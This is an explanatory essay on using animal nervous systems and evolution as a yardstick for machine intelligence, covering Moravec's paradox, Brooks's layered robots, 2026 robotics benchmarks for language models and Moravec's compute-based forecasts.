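# Evolution as a yardstick for machine intelligence: comparing AI systems with animal nervous systems

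## What it means to measure machines against evolved animals

Natural selection has shaped nervous systems for more than half a billion years, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have long used the results as a yardstick for machines. Insect flight is a common example. Researchers in Seattle filmed fruit flies, whose brains are the size of a grain of salt, at 7,500 frames a second while an expanding shadow imitated an approaching predator. The flies rolled into a banked turn, at times past 90 degrees, and changed course in less than a hundredth of a second, according to the University of Washington's *Fruit flies, fighter jets use similar nimble tactics when under attack* (2014). Flies beat their wings 200 times a second, so the change of course took two wingbeats at most.

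General-purpose AI systems in 2026 are far slower than animals at controlling a body. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models (programs trained on large amounts of text, and now usually images too) control of robots, most of them simulated. Keeping a legged robot upright by commanding its joints takes about 83 commands a second, but the models managed only one every two and a half to five seconds. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation between commands so that slowness alone would not decide the outcome. The models still mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, and none ever got a humanoid robot up off the floor.

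Drones allow a closer comparison with the fly. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten models pilot drones towards a target. The four leading commercial models took 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per decision, during which a fruit fly could beat its wings 280 to 700 times. The slower of these models tended to lose moving targets. The best model succeeded in about two thirds of its simulated flights.

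Figures like these go out of date quickly. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six tabletop tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen, with a real pair of robot arms. The best average score was 48 percent, and the fastest model needed 1.1 minutes for each step of a task, but the record score had been doubling about every 54 days from July to October 2026. It can double only once more before reaching the 100 percent limit. In *RoboColosseum* (2026), general models matched or beat specialised robot controllers at handling objects, though even the strongest systems finished few tasks. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested models on harder tasks in simulated workplaces, such as welding a bracket to a plate, and no model completed any of the 25 test tasks.

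The choice of machine also matters. Large language models are poorly suited to reflexes, but when Berman and colleagues put a ready-made walking controller between the model and the joints, so that the model only had to steer, the newer models could find their way through simple environments.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from cases where animals outperform machines. Some infer that general intelligence in machines is far off. Others argue that machine intelligence must be feasible because evolution produced both the fly and the human brain without an engineer. The question here is what an animal's superiority at some skill shows, if anything, about how far AI is from general intelligence, meaning competence across most cognitive tasks people do. Definitions differ, notably over whether physical work counts.

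### Evolution as an optimiser

Organisms differ in ways they pass on to their offspring. Mutation keeps adding new differences, and in most animals sex reshuffles the existing ones. Variants whose carriers leave more surviving offspring become more common, and after many generations the population consists largely of organisms that are good at surviving and breeding where they live. Nobody directs this process, but it has the form of a search, with a supply of candidates, a test, and a tendency for the better candidates to persist. Evolutionary optimisation means natural selection viewed as a search for designs that work. Brains evolved around half a billion years ago, according to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, and rudimentary nervous systems are older.

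Evolution selects for reproductive success, so it favors greater intelligence only when the reproductive benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and often they don't. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives several reasons. Improvements to intelligence often require more energy or slow an animal's growth to maturity. In very dangerous environments, most animals die before better learning can make up for these drawbacks. Much selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the ongoing competition between immune systems and parasites. The half a billion years over which brains evolved are therefore a poor measure of how much effort went into producing intelligence.

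Evolution is also a short-sighted search, because each generation has to survive. A lineage can reach a better design only through intermediate steps that are themselves good enough. It can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the animal worse even though some quite different design would be better. Inherited designs constrain evolution further. For example, the vertebrate eye has a blind spot because its nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it. The octopus eye, which evolved separately, has no such hole. An engineer would reroute the vertebrate fibres, but that change hasn't evolved in any vertebrate lineage.

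Evolved designs can still be very good for the resources they use. Bomphrey, Nakata and colleagues (2016), in *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, used a computer model to compare a dragonfly's corrugated forewing with a smoothed copy. The smoothed wing glided slightly better by one standard measure, with a maximum lift-to-drag ratio of 3.38 against 3.23. But the corrugations let the wing resist bending with very little material, and they reduce aerodynamic performance only slightly. A comparison based on airflow alone would count the corrugations as a flaw and miss this structural benefit.

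Body size is another constraint on nervous systems. The smallest insects have brains of about 10,000 cells or fewer, and one wasp species has only 215 brain neurons that still contain a nucleus. Yet *Arthropod spatial cognition* reports that these insects have a complete set of behaviours, including flight, mating and the search for hosts. Such an animal shows that its level of performance is physically possible with its weight and energy use. A machine allowed more of either might do better. The animal's existence doesn't show how hard it would be for an engineer to match, and people have tried to estimate that from the evolutionary record in more than one way.

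### Three arguments from the same history

According to the argument from duration, seeing and moving must be harder to build than abstract reasoning, because they took hundreds of millions of years to evolve to their present state and abstract reasoning took far less. The roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks gave the best-known versions. The argument depends on the assumption that evolutionary time measures engineering difficulty, and the limits of evolution as an optimiser give reason to doubt it. A skill may appear late because nothing selected for it earlier, or because it needed some other organ first.

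An old skill can also have a simple core. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species*, reconstructed the flight paths of robber flies and killer flies as they pursued moving targets. The paths are explained by proportional navigation, a rule in which the pursuer turns at a rate proportional to the rate at which its line of sight to the target rotates. Engineers use the same rule to steer homing missiles. No one could have inferred from the age of the skill that this part of it was simple. Other parts of the hunt may well be difficult, since the fly must also pick out its prey and control its wings.

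The argument from missing skills holds that today's AI systems must be far from general intelligence because they cannot do what an insect does. The conclusion follows only with a further premise that connects the insect's skill to general intelligence. One candidate is that the skill is part of general intelligence. That cannot be true of the banked turn, which is 50 times faster than the blink of a human eye and which no person can perform. It might be true of sensorimotor control more broadly, meaning the use of the senses to steer the body from moment to moment, but that depends largely on how general intelligence is defined.

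Machines do not seem to gain abilities in the same order as animals. This is a problem for the other possible basis for the argument, which is that abilities come in a fixed order, so a machine below the fly must be far below the human. In the trials by Berman and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote programs that were good at balancing a four-legged robot, but the models lagged far behind when they controlled its motors directly. No animal has ever been able to write such a program but unable to balance. A more careful version of the argument would treat the missing skill as a symptom of some deeper lack, such as an inability to learn quickly from experience, and would need evidence of that lack.

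The argument from precedent runs the other way. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, Moravec observed, and the human brain shows the same for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom set the reasoning out in steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
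3. If that is non-hard for evolution, then engineers should not find a machine of human-level intelligence extremely difficult to build.
4. A machine that is not extremely difficult to build will probably exist before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the argument's first and last claims and question the two in between. The inference from "intelligence evolved" to "it was not hard to evolve" is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can find themselves only where observers evolved. Whether intelligence arises on most planets with life or on one in 10^1000 of them, every civilisation that asks the question will find that evolution produced its ancestors. They think other features of the evolutionary record can get round part of this problem, and that the argument should still raise one's confidence somewhat. The step from evolution to engineers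 needs a reason from outside biology to trust that people can do what selection did. They point out that with enough of this trust, the appeal to evolution becomes superfluous.

The argument from duration and the argument from precedent are hard to combine because they are strongest under opposite assumptions about how efficiently evolution searches. A less efficient search would be easier for engineers to beat, but the long time it took to produce vision and movement would then be weaker evidence that these are hard. Anyone who argues that robots are far off because movement took so long to evolve, and that machine reasoning is near because evolution was blind, needs to explain how efficient the search was.

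### Neurons, synapses and FLOP/s

Some comparisons between animals and machines are based on size. A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them and, if the total is strong enough, sends a signal on. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes its signal to another, and synapses differ in strength. The usual unit for computers is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP is used for the total amount of arithmetic in a task, such as training a model, while FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine carries out each second.

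A fruit fly's brain contains about 100,000 neurons and 100 million synapses. Shulman and Bostrom put an ant at 250,000 neurons and a honeybee at just under a million. The usual figure for a human is 86 billion, roughly 90,000 times as many as a honeybee.

These neuron counts are all approximate. A map of one female fruit fly's neurons and synapses, called a connectome, has 139,255 neurons in the version that *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* describes as the latest. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, got about 199,000 by breaking tissue down into loose cell nuclei and counting those. For the honeybee, *Maximized complexity in miniaturized brains* cites 960,000, while *Arthropod spatial cognition* puts a worker at about 810,000.

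The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than its fame suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces it to a study of four male brains, with a mean of 86.1 billion neurons and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. The standard error of the mean is therefore 8.1/√4, or about 4 billion. The 95 percent margin for a sample of four is 3.18 times that, about 13 billion, which puts the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, gave 61 to 73 billion. Goriely takes 61 to 99 billion as the range of the estimates. This uncertainty matters little for comparisons with insects, because the human brain has many thousands of times more neurons than an insect's.

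Having more neurons does not by itself make an animal more intelligent. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. But 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, and the paper suggests that this concentration is linked to specialised sensing and movement.

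Converting neurons into FLOP/s adds a much bigger uncertainty. Shulman and Bostrom put the compute needed to simulate one neuron at about 1,000 FLOP/s with a very simple model and 1.2 million with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the cell's electrical behaviour realistically. More detailed models need a thousand to ten thousand times as much compute as Hodgkin-Huxley, and models that lump neurons together need a hundred to a thousand times less than the simple one. Simulating a fruit fly's 10^5 neurons therefore takes 10^8 FLOP/s with the simple model and about 10^11 with Hodgkin-Huxley, and the least and most demanding models differ by a factor of around ten billion. These figures are for simulating neurons, and it is unknown how much of that detail a machine needs in order to behave like a fly.

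### Evolution, learning and training

Three processes can make a system better at a task, and comparisons between animals and AI often slide from one to another.

| Process | What changes | Over what time | On what signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Which heritable variants are common in a population | Many generations, up to hundreds of millions of years | Reproductive success |
| Learning within a lifetime | One animal's nervous system, largely the strengths of its synapses | Seconds to years | Rewards, harms, errors and other experience |
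| Training of a model | The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output | Hours to months | A score that developers choose, such as prediction error or a reward |

Training a model resembles an animal's learning because it adjusts a single system in response to its errors. It also resembles evolution because it usually starts from random weights, without the structure that a newborn animal inherits. Neither comparison is exact, and an estimate of how efficiently machines learn can change a great deal depending on the comparison chosen.

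Developers can also train a model directly on the skill they want, which natural selection never does. Park and colleagues took a small, fast model that had failed every simulated drone flight and trained it further on examples of drone actions. Its success rate in simulation rose to 31 percent, and the model outperformed the much larger commercial models in real flight.

A trained model can also improve without any change to its weights, because the record of its earlier attempts becomes part of its input. In simple control tasks such as balancing a pendulum, Berman and colleagues found that older and newer models did about equally well on the first try, with one exception, but the newer ones did better on later tries. This improvement is closer to learning within a lifetime than training is, although the model loses what it learned once the record is gone.

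## Moravec and Brooks: treating old skills as hard skills

Hans Moravec gave an early version of his argument from evolution in an appendix to his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), which was about a robot that navigated by camera. He observed that almost all animals with anything like intelligence are large and mobile. Plants and animals that stay in one place have no image-forming eyes and no complex nervous system. Most molluscs are slow, nearly blind shellfish, but their fast-moving relatives, the octopuses and squid, have good eyes and large brains. Moravec suggested that moving through a varied world rewards general-purpose abilities, and that mobile robots might lead to machine intelligence by the same route.

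Moravec's experience in the laboratory supported the same view. In *Robots That Rove* (1984), he recalled that the first AI programs played games and proved theorems in narrow domains nearly as well as people, almost at the first attempt. Around 1965 researchers began connecting computers to cameras and mechanical arms. These systems had larger programs and more powerful computers, but they could only sometimes find a block on a dark table and pick it up. Shakey, a mobile robot from about 1970, took an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene, although Moravec still considered its planning program, STRIPS, unmatched in 1984. The Stanford Cart, the robot from his thesis, computed for about 15 minutes before each one-metre move and took five hours to cross a large room.

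Moravec gave the best-known statement of the contrast in *Mind Children* (1988), where he wrote that it is fairly easy to get a computer to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Later writers broadened this into Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks people find hard, such as logic, are easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as seeing and walking, are hard for machines.

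Moravec's explanation was that evolution has built a billion years of experience of the world into the sensory and motor parts of the brain. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", perhaps less than 100,000 years old and effective only because the older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. On this account, people find seeing easy because they have evolved to be extremely good at it, while they are still bad at logic and so find it hard.

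### Brooks's timeline

Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added dates to the argument in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). The table lists the main dates and adds the share of time that had already passed by each one, measured both from the first cells and from the first vertebrates.

| First appearance | Brooks's date (years ago) | Time passed since first cells | Time passed since first vertebrates |
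|---|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion | 0% | – |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million | 84% | 0% |
| Insects | 450 million | 87% | 18% |
| Mammals | 250 million | 93% | 55% |
| Primates | 120 million | 97% | 78% |
| Humans | 2.5 million | 99.93% | 99.5% |
| Agriculture | 19,000 | 99.9995% | 99.997% |

By Brooks's dates, 87 percent of the time since the first cells had passed before insects appeared, and only 0.07 percent has passed since the first humans. Writing, which he put at less than 5,000 years old, has existed for about 1/700,000 of that time. Some of his dates are wrong by current estimates. For example, he dated the first dinosaurs to 330 million years ago, and the present figure is nearer 240 million. Corrections of this size don't change the proportions much.

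Brooks inferred that language, expert knowledge and reason must be fairly simple once an organism can move around in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. He judged that older ability to be much harder because it took most of evolutionary time to develop.

### Robots built in layers

Most AI researchers of the 1980s divided intelligence into modules, such as one for perception and another for reasoning about the symbols that perception delivered. No module produced any behaviour on its own. Brooks instead built complete robots, several of them insect-like, that could do something simple from the start, and then added abilities on top. His *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) argued against the traditional reliance on internal models of the world. Critics thought he rejected all internal representations. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical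 Perspective* reproduces his reply that he rejected the traditional schemes but allowed partial models.

In Brooks's subsumption architecture, each layer connects sensing to action. A signal from a higher layer can block or replace a lower layer's signals for only two ticks of the robot's clock, or 0.08 seconds in most of the robots, so the lower layer takes over again unless the higher one keeps sending.

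Allen, the first of these robots, had three layers. In the lowest, each sonar echo acted as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and the robot moved in the direction of the combined force. The next layer added a random heading about every ten seconds, and the top layer steered towards distant places. The lowest layer kept avoiding nearby obstacles, so the upper two did not have to.

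The robot Herbert collected empty soda cans from people's desks. Its arm began to move when its wheels stopped turning, without any signal that the robot had found a can. Its hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it. Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing a kilogram, walked over rough ground without a central record of where its legs were.

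The smallest robot, the bug-like Squirt, weighed about 50 grams. It hid in dark corners and came out towards noises some minutes after they had stopped. Its entire control program took up 1,300 bytes, less than a page of text. Such a short program is awkward for the argument from evolutionary age, which holds that sensing and moving account for most of the difficulty, but the obvious answer is that Squirt did very little of what an insect does.

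The difficulties grew as the goals became more ambitious. In 1990 Brooks listed these problems as unsolved: making more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate, merging information from several senses, and automating the building of new behaviours. The blog Artificial Human Companions describes a 2016 interview in which he said "Not much progress was made", and the blog's writer thinks the revolution had petered out. It did produce one household product, the robot vacuum cleaner. iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, sold millions of them, and according to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) a vacuum cleaner is still the most capable robot in a typical household.

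### Whether time measures difficulty

Neither Moravec nor Brooks set the argument out formally. It needs something like these premises:

1. Evolution took much longer to produce sensing and moving than to produce reasoning.
2. The longer evolution took over a skill, the harder the skill is to design.
3. What is hard for evolution to design is hard for engineers.
4. Reasoning works only on top of sensing and moving, in machines as well as in animals.

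Premises 1 to 3 together imply that a robot that sees and walks will be harder to build than a program that reasons. Brooks's argument also needs premise 4, because he held that researchers should build the older abilities first.

How much longer sensing and moving took to evolve depends on the starting point. Nautilus' *Where Did the Brain Come From* dates the first sponges, which have no nervous system, to about 600 million years ago, after 3 billion years in which all life was single-celled. Some single cells swim and respond to light, but counting those 3 billion years as time spent on seeing and walking is hard to justify. Of the time since the first vertebrates, only 18 percent passed before the first insects, and 81 percent passed between the first insects and the first humans. Anyone who measures difficulty by time would then have to conclude that most of the difficulty lies in going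 beyond the abilities of insects, which is roughly the opposite of what Brooks wanted to show.

Reasoning looks recent on either timescale if it began with humans, but that is doubtful for problem solving, which Brooks counted among the late and simple abilities. Moravec described an octopus that found a lobster in a corked fishbowl, probed the bowl from several sides and then pulled out the cork. By his account, the last common ancestor of octopuses and people had only a few neurons, so problem solving either evolved more than once or is extremely old. Scientific American reports that researchers including Michael Levin have found hallmarks of learning, memory and problem solving even outside brains. The claim of a late origin is safest for language, mathematics and formal logic.

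A bigger problem with the premise that time measures difficulty is that a skill can take a long time to appear for reasons unrelated to its design. Fast-moving animals use a lot of oxygen, and for most of Earth's history the sea held little of it. Scientists still dispute how much this delayed the first large animals, but any delay it caused doesn't reflect the difficulty of designing nervous systems. Body size also matters. Moravec thought that the minimum size of a nerve cell limited the complexity of insects, and that the demands of flight limited the size of birds.

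How long a skill takes to evolve also depends on opportunity. Most mammals stayed small while dinosaurs were the dominant large land animals, and many lineages grew much larger after the extinction 66 million years ago. A brain that can control grasping hands is of little use before hands evolve. Coombs and Trestman (2024), in *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, accordingly used the distribution of 35 traits across the animal kingdom to trace how complex brains first arose. Science in Public's *Five steps to a world of intelligent life*, a press release on work by Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein, describes five major changes in what brains could compute over a billion years. If progress came mainly in a few such changes, the years between them are a poor guide to how hard each one was.

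Counting how often a skill evolved gives a different ranking of difficulty from counting the years of evolution behind it. Convergent evolution, the separate evolution of a similar trait in distantly related lineages, suggests that the trait is fairly easy to evolve for animals with the right body and way of life. Image-forming eyes evolved in vertebrates and separately in octopuses and squid, while human language evolved once, as far as anyone knows. By this count, vision is easier than language. The count isn't decisive either, since language may be rare because few animals would benefit from it. But the two methods disagree, so the evolutionary record doesn't support a single ranking of difficulty.

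Skills that evolved long ago are clearly not always hard for engineers to reproduce. Ege Erdil, a researcher writing for Epoch AI, thinks Moravec's explanation captures something important, but he points out that basic communication is an old skill and computers can exchange information far faster than people can. Chess doesn't establish that the skills people are good at must be hard for a machine, though it seems to support Moravec. People find chess hard and, according to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), playing it far better than they do is not difficult computationally, but this shows only that people are bad at chess.

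Moravec (2003) estimated that robots were retracing the evolution of human intelligence at about 10 million times its original speed. At that rate, they would cover the 550 million years since the first vertebrates in 55 years. He used evolution as a guide to the order in which abilities would arrive, and optimistically expected robots to reach human level before 2050.

### Whether machines need the old skills first

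Perhaps late skills evolved quickly only because the early ones were in place. Brooks considered a rival reading of his timeline, in which symbols were the key invention. On this reading, progress was rapid once evolution had produced symbols, so AI researchers could skip the earlier stages and start there. He rejected this because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots like his. He argued that symbols are useful only when sensors and motors connect them to the world. The performance of these robots was reasonable evidence about robotics in 1990, but it doesn't show that a program without a body cannot reason.

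Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, gave a reason to think that a machine could calculate well without senses. He compared calculation to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. People can calculate only by calming the turbulence through intense concentration, but a machine doesn't need the deep water. An abacus, for example, has no senses, yet it holds numbers more reliably than human memory does.

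Language models have since provided a clearer test of Premise 4. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) notes that these models can solve mathematical olympiad problems at gold-medal level but cannot write down the answer with a pencil. The premise is therefore false if it means a machine must be able to act in the world before it can do advanced mathematics.

Reasoning may still depend on the old skills to some degree. Language models learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have absorbed some of what physical experience teaches and missed the rest. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) suggests that language models lack the connection between simple and complex abilities that children develop, and that this explains both Moravec's paradox and the models' lack of robustness. If this is right, skipping the old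 skills makes a machine's reasoning less reliable but doesn't prevent it. Early results from tests adapted from child psychology, such as working out what a scene looks like from another position, gave the idea some support. The paper treats this as an empirical question, and results from early 2025 are weak evidence about current models.

### Narayanan's critique

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a broader criticism in January 2026. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, he wrote that nobody had tested the paradox. A proper test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, and plot the two against each other.

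Narayanan thinks the pattern comes from the tasks that researchers choose to discuss. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging the brightness of an image, and researchers rarely write papers about them. Others seem to be hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. That leaves tasks like playing soccer, which is easy for people and hard for AI, and searching the web, which is hard for people and easy for AI.

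This effect can be strong. Suppose 100 tasks are split evenly among the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, so the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is zero. If researchers pay attention to only 5 of the tasks that are easy for both, 5 of those that are hard for both, and all of the other 50, the correlation among these 60 tasks is −0.67. An earlier forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, made much the same point, attributing the selection to which cases people remember.

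This is a good objection to the popular version of the paradox, that what is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa. It is weaker against what Moravec wrote in 1988. He compared games and intelligence tests with a small child's perception and movement, and the existence of tic-tac-toe doesn't affect which of these two groups of skills machines mastered first.

Schaal (2025) attempted something like a test in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*. He reasoned that people should differ little in skills that evolution has had a long time to optimise, and differ a lot in recent ones such as mathematics. He used this variation and three other factors, such as the amount of available data, to score about 19,000 work tasks from a United States government database. Management and science jobs were the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs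 the least. But an AI model assigned the scores, and Schaal compared the results mainly with other exposure indices. He did not measure how well machines perform the tasks, so his study does not refute Narayanan's claim that the paradox is untested.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. He argues that reasoning may be new, but it builds on abilities that animal brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could acquire without them. Moravec had accepted that reasoning builds on these older abilities, but the two disagree about how much programs like STRIPS had achieved. Narayanan argues that these programs worked only in closed domains with fully specified rules and failed on real problems that needed common sense. He therefore thinks the paradox misleads people by making superhuman reasoning in open-ended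 fields look imminent and capable robots look safely distant.

### Computer vision and the case for scarce data

Narayanan's main counterexample to Moravec's paradox is computer vision, which people used to cite as a standard case of it. Vision evolved hundreds of millions of years ago, and for decades it looked intractable for machines. Then, around 2012, object recognition improved dramatically within a couple of years when researchers trained neural networks on graphics processors, chips that carry out many calculations at once. Most of the scientific ideas behind this dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children*.

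The order of events still fits Moravec's view. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at marking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s, as Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. The cause of the delay also fits, because Moravec already expected vision to wait for faster hardware. In 1984 he wrote that his planned outdoor robot would need computers about 100 times faster than the ones his laboratory had. But the counterexample shows that a skill's evolutionary age does not predict when machines will acquire it. In 2010, the age of vision gave no sign that the wait was nearly over. Evolutionary age is no better a guide to robotics now, given how fast the robot-arm scores that Leet and colleagues tracked were rising in 2026.

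The best defence of Moravec's paradox attributes it mostly to missing data, not to old skills being hard in themselves. The robotics company Physical Intelligence argues that people are so practised at handling objects that they do it without conscious thought, and so cannot explain how. Programmers therefore cannot write the skill down as rules, and nobody posts detailed instructions online for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan. Language models learn from what people have written, so they learn mathematics but not how to scrub a pan. On this view, evolution matters only because it made the skills unconscious.

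Physical Intelligence tested its general robot model on household challenges proposed by an outside roboticist, Benjie Holson, such as using a key, turning a sock inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich. With under nine hours of additional data for most tasks, the robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts on average. A standard vision-language model given the same additional training, but without the earlier training on robot data, never completed a task and got 9 percent of the way on average. So Brooks was right that knowledge from words and pictures does not amount to physical skill. But the successful model also drew on a language model's knowledge, and its physical training came afterwards, the reverse of the order he recommended.

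The company has a commercial interest in believing that more robot data will solve the problem, and a robot that fails nearly half the time is not ready to work in a kitchen. But the availability of data explains progress in vision better than evolutionary age does. People had put huge numbers of photographs online, many with captions, so models had plenty to learn from once processors were fast enough. No comparable record exists of the forces in a hand as it turns a key. If that is the main obstacle, how soon robots catch up will depend on how quickly companies can collect such records and how many a model needs, rather than on the age of the skill.

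## Honeybees and image classifiers: comparing by computing power

Moravec also compared animals with machines in a way that ignored how old a skill was. He estimated how much computing an animal's brain does, worked out when a computer of that power would be affordable, and expected machines with roughly that animal's abilities to follow. This is compute matching, which means pairing a machine with an animal whose brain is estimated to do as much computation, then expecting the two to have similar abilities.

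The method grew out of a disagreement in the 1970s. Moravec's doctoral adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs. Those computers carried out about a million instructions per second, or 1 MIPS. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that such a machine was far too slow for even basic stereo vision in real time. He concluded that doing the job of a whole nervous system would take much more computing power, and he tried to work out how much.

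### From the retina to the whole brain

Nobody can count a brain's operations directly, so Moravec began with a piece of nerve tissue whose job he could compare with a working program. The retina, at the back of the eye, does more than detect light. Its neurons also pick out edges and movement before any signal reaches the rest of the brain, and robot vision programs do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, made the comparison in these steps:

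1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports edges or motion in its own patch of the image.
2. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

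The first three steps rest on known anatomy and on programs that existed. The fourth assumes the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called this "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

Scaling up from the retina to the brain gives results that differ by a factor of 100, depending on how one measures size. For *Mind Children* in 1988, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations a second. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the figure to 10^14. But his 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by those counts would give 10^12, the same figure he estimated in 1974 by comparing switching operations in brains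 and circuits.

Moravec used computer chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer. That is about one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a person, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But Moravec had no independent measurement of this efficiency, and he said it varies enormously between tasks. He put people's ability at general calculation below a millionth of 1 MIPS, an efficiency of less than one part in 10^14. If efficiency can vary that much, a close chess match is compatible with almost any estimate of the brain's power.

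The conversion is less reliable for insects than for people. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec conceded that this probably isn't enough to simulate a real neuron. He meant it for efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons, and he thought almost all nervous systems contain groups that large. This works best where many neurons do the same job, as in the retina. But he described insects as apparently hardwired from birth, with a special function for every neuron, which would leave a programmer less repetition to exploit. He still applied the same rate to a housefly's 100,000 neurons and got 100 MIPS, the power of the computer in Navlab, a self-driving vehicle that could follow roads.

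### The predicted dates

Moravec turned these figures into dates by plotting how much computing $1,000 had bought since 1900. After the Second World War, computers doubled in capacity every two years. The doubling time fell to 18 months in the 1980s and to about 12 months in the late 1990s. In *Mind Children* he expected $10 million supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to do so by 2030. By 1998 his target was ten times higher, but he still expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s because prices had fallen faster than before.

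Because computing power grows exponentially, errors in Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power change his predictions of when computers would match it fairly little. If computing power doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 years and a hundredfold error by less than seven.

Hans Moravec expected robots to reach animal levels of intelligence on the way to human levels. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* describes the computing power and abilities of the first three generations of robots, and his book *Robot* (1999) placed the generations a decade apart.

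| Generation | Computing power | Expected date | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | 2010 | Almost any simple chore, but only as programmed |
| Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | 2020 | Improve slowly through reward and punishment |
| Monkey | 5 million MIPS | 2030 | Learn quickly by rehearsing in a simulated world |
| Human | 100 million MIPS | 2040 | Match a person's intellectual abilities |

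Accounts differ on what Moravec predicted in 1988. A critique by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) opens with an imaginary Moravec predicting strong AI in "2010 or thereabouts". That date probably comes from his forecast for supercomputers, which concerned hardware alone. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) gives 2028, the year his line for artificial computing power crosses the line for the brain. His book *Mind Children* also predicts that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years, or by 2038.

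The hardware arrived roughly on schedule or early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations a second, meeting the supercomputer forecast years early. Measured by raw arithmetic, a more generous standard than general instructions, consumer graphics cards passed the mouse's figure in the 2000s and the monkey's in the mid-2010s. By the mid-2020s the fastest cards cost around $2,000 and did about 10^14 operations a second, the figure for a human.

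Robotics has progressed more slowly than a comparison with animal evolution would suggest. In 2010, no single robot could do nearly every simple chore, and the best model that Leet and colleagues tested in 2026 still scored below half on tabletop tasks. Meanwhile, language models learned to solve olympiad mathematics problems without first acquiring the abilities of a lizard. Computing power was necessary for both kinds of progress, but it didn't determine which abilities came first.

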